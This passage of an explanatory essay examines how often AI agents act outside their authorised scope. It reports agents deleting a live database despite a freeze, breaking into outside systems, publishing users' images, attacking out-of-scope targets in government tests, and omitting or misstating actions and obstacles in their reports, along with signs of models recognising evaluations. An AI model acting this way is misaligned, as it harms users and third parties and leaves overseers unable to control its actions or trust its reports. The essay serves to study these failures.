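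Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to act outside the boundaries it has been given. The evidence is an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, which Anthropic has extended to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks seem especially relevant, because an agent that can't enrol Ann in a full course has a reason to look for a way around the limit. In November 2026 Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the company's statement that the model underlying both did as well as or better than recent versions on most measures of alignment.

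The developers ran these tests on products they sell, which is a reason for caution. But OpenAI has also acted on an unfavourable result.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model fell short on scope and authorisation and was not good enough at telling users what it had done. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

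Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model would carry on with a task without asking the user for permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at not giving up before a task was complete, which OpenAI wanted. Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its scope and still have it push through obstacles. The same trade-off appeared in the confirmation experiment in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where agents that asked more often finished fewer tasks.

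The two reasons make each other worse. If an agent changes something outside its scope but reports the change accurately, someone can try to repair the damage, as Bird did when his agent told him about the waiting list. If the agent leaves the change out of its report, the user has to discover it some other way.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and said it would look for the cause of the problem. In October the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, which it described as more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what had stopped it, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). It also released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6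 Cyber* says OpenAI trained this model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised.

The replacement for the cancelled model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. At least one of the two problems remains. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, more often leave obstacles they met out of their reports on their work. OpenAI says it is investigating. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. This weakens the evidence from any simulated test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real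 use.

### Out-of-scope targets in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a much less favourable comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 28 September 2026. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that was not part of its task, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The tests were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous activity) were switched off.

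This appears to contradict OpenAI's statement that Astra keeps to its scope better than Sol, but both results could be correct. OpenAI's 54,000 tasks were coding work, while the institute tested attacks on computer networks. The institute's figure also counts only completed attacks, so it depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. Suppose both models tried to attack out-of-scope targets in 30% of runs. If Astra nearly always succeeded and Sol succeeded one time in five, the results would be about 29% and 6%. Astra may also have tried more often.

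Completed attacks matter to the owner of a system outside the scope, whatever the explanation for them. The comparison suggests that as a model becomes more skilled, its conduct has to improve just to keep the number of harmful changes constant. It doesn't show how often the released version would carry out such attacks, because the test removed one layer of protection and set up a situation in which an attack was possible.

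### Incidents on real systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account on X, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, so its write set was empty. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

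A year later, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Digital Trends reports that they compromised outside accounts and gained access to the company's systems. Their task belonged to a test environment, so a write set limited to that environment would have excluded all changes to outside accounts. OpenAI had meant the agents to stay inside the environment, but its enforcement failed.

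OpenAI has also found more than 50 cases in which its agents took images that ChatGPT users had supplied and posted them on photo-sharing websites, according to Engadget. The agents changed what was on a third party's site and who could see the pictures. Someone who gives a chatbot a picture to work on has not normally agreed to its publication. A write set that exempts new objects, as Dafny's does, would have allowed the posting, because an upload creates a record without altering an existing one. A comparison of the user's own files before and after the task would also have shown nothing wrong.

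Engadget lists Australia's Medicare system among the services that OpenAI's agents broke into, and Rai describes a model gaining access to an Australian health database. If the agent only read records there, it changed nothing, so no write set would have ruled out what it did. Protecting patients' privacy would require limiting the agent's whole footprint, including what it may read.

### Why incidents give no rate

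Calculating a failure rate requires the number of tasks as well as the number of failures. Fifty published images would be 0.5% of 10,000 tasks involving images, or 0.005% of a million. Comparing companies also requires both numbers. In an earlier evaluation by the UK institute, agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, but they had permission to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events identified in that evaluation involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Sol's rate would be lower than that of the other laboratory's models if both had made the same number of attempts, but higher if Sol had made far fewer.

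It isn't clear how to count incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. This could count as one incident or 700, but the 700 would not be independent because the agents had exchanged messages.

The known cases are also a biased sample. The public learned of the Replit deletion because the customer was well known and wrote about it, and of OpenAI's incidents because the company searched its records. OpenAI has said it may find more. A stray comment on a ticket seldom attracts the attention that a deleted database does, and in a shared system people may assume a colleague wrote the comment.

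To estimate the violation rate in ordinary use, someone would have to take a random sample of real tasks, write down what each one permitted, and check a complete log of the agent's changes. The sample would have to be large. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An agent that completed all 201 tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* without a violation could therefore have a true rate of about 1.5% on tasks like those. To show with 95% confidence that its agent makes a stray change in fewer than one enrolment in 10,000, a university would need about 30,000 enrolments with no stray changes.
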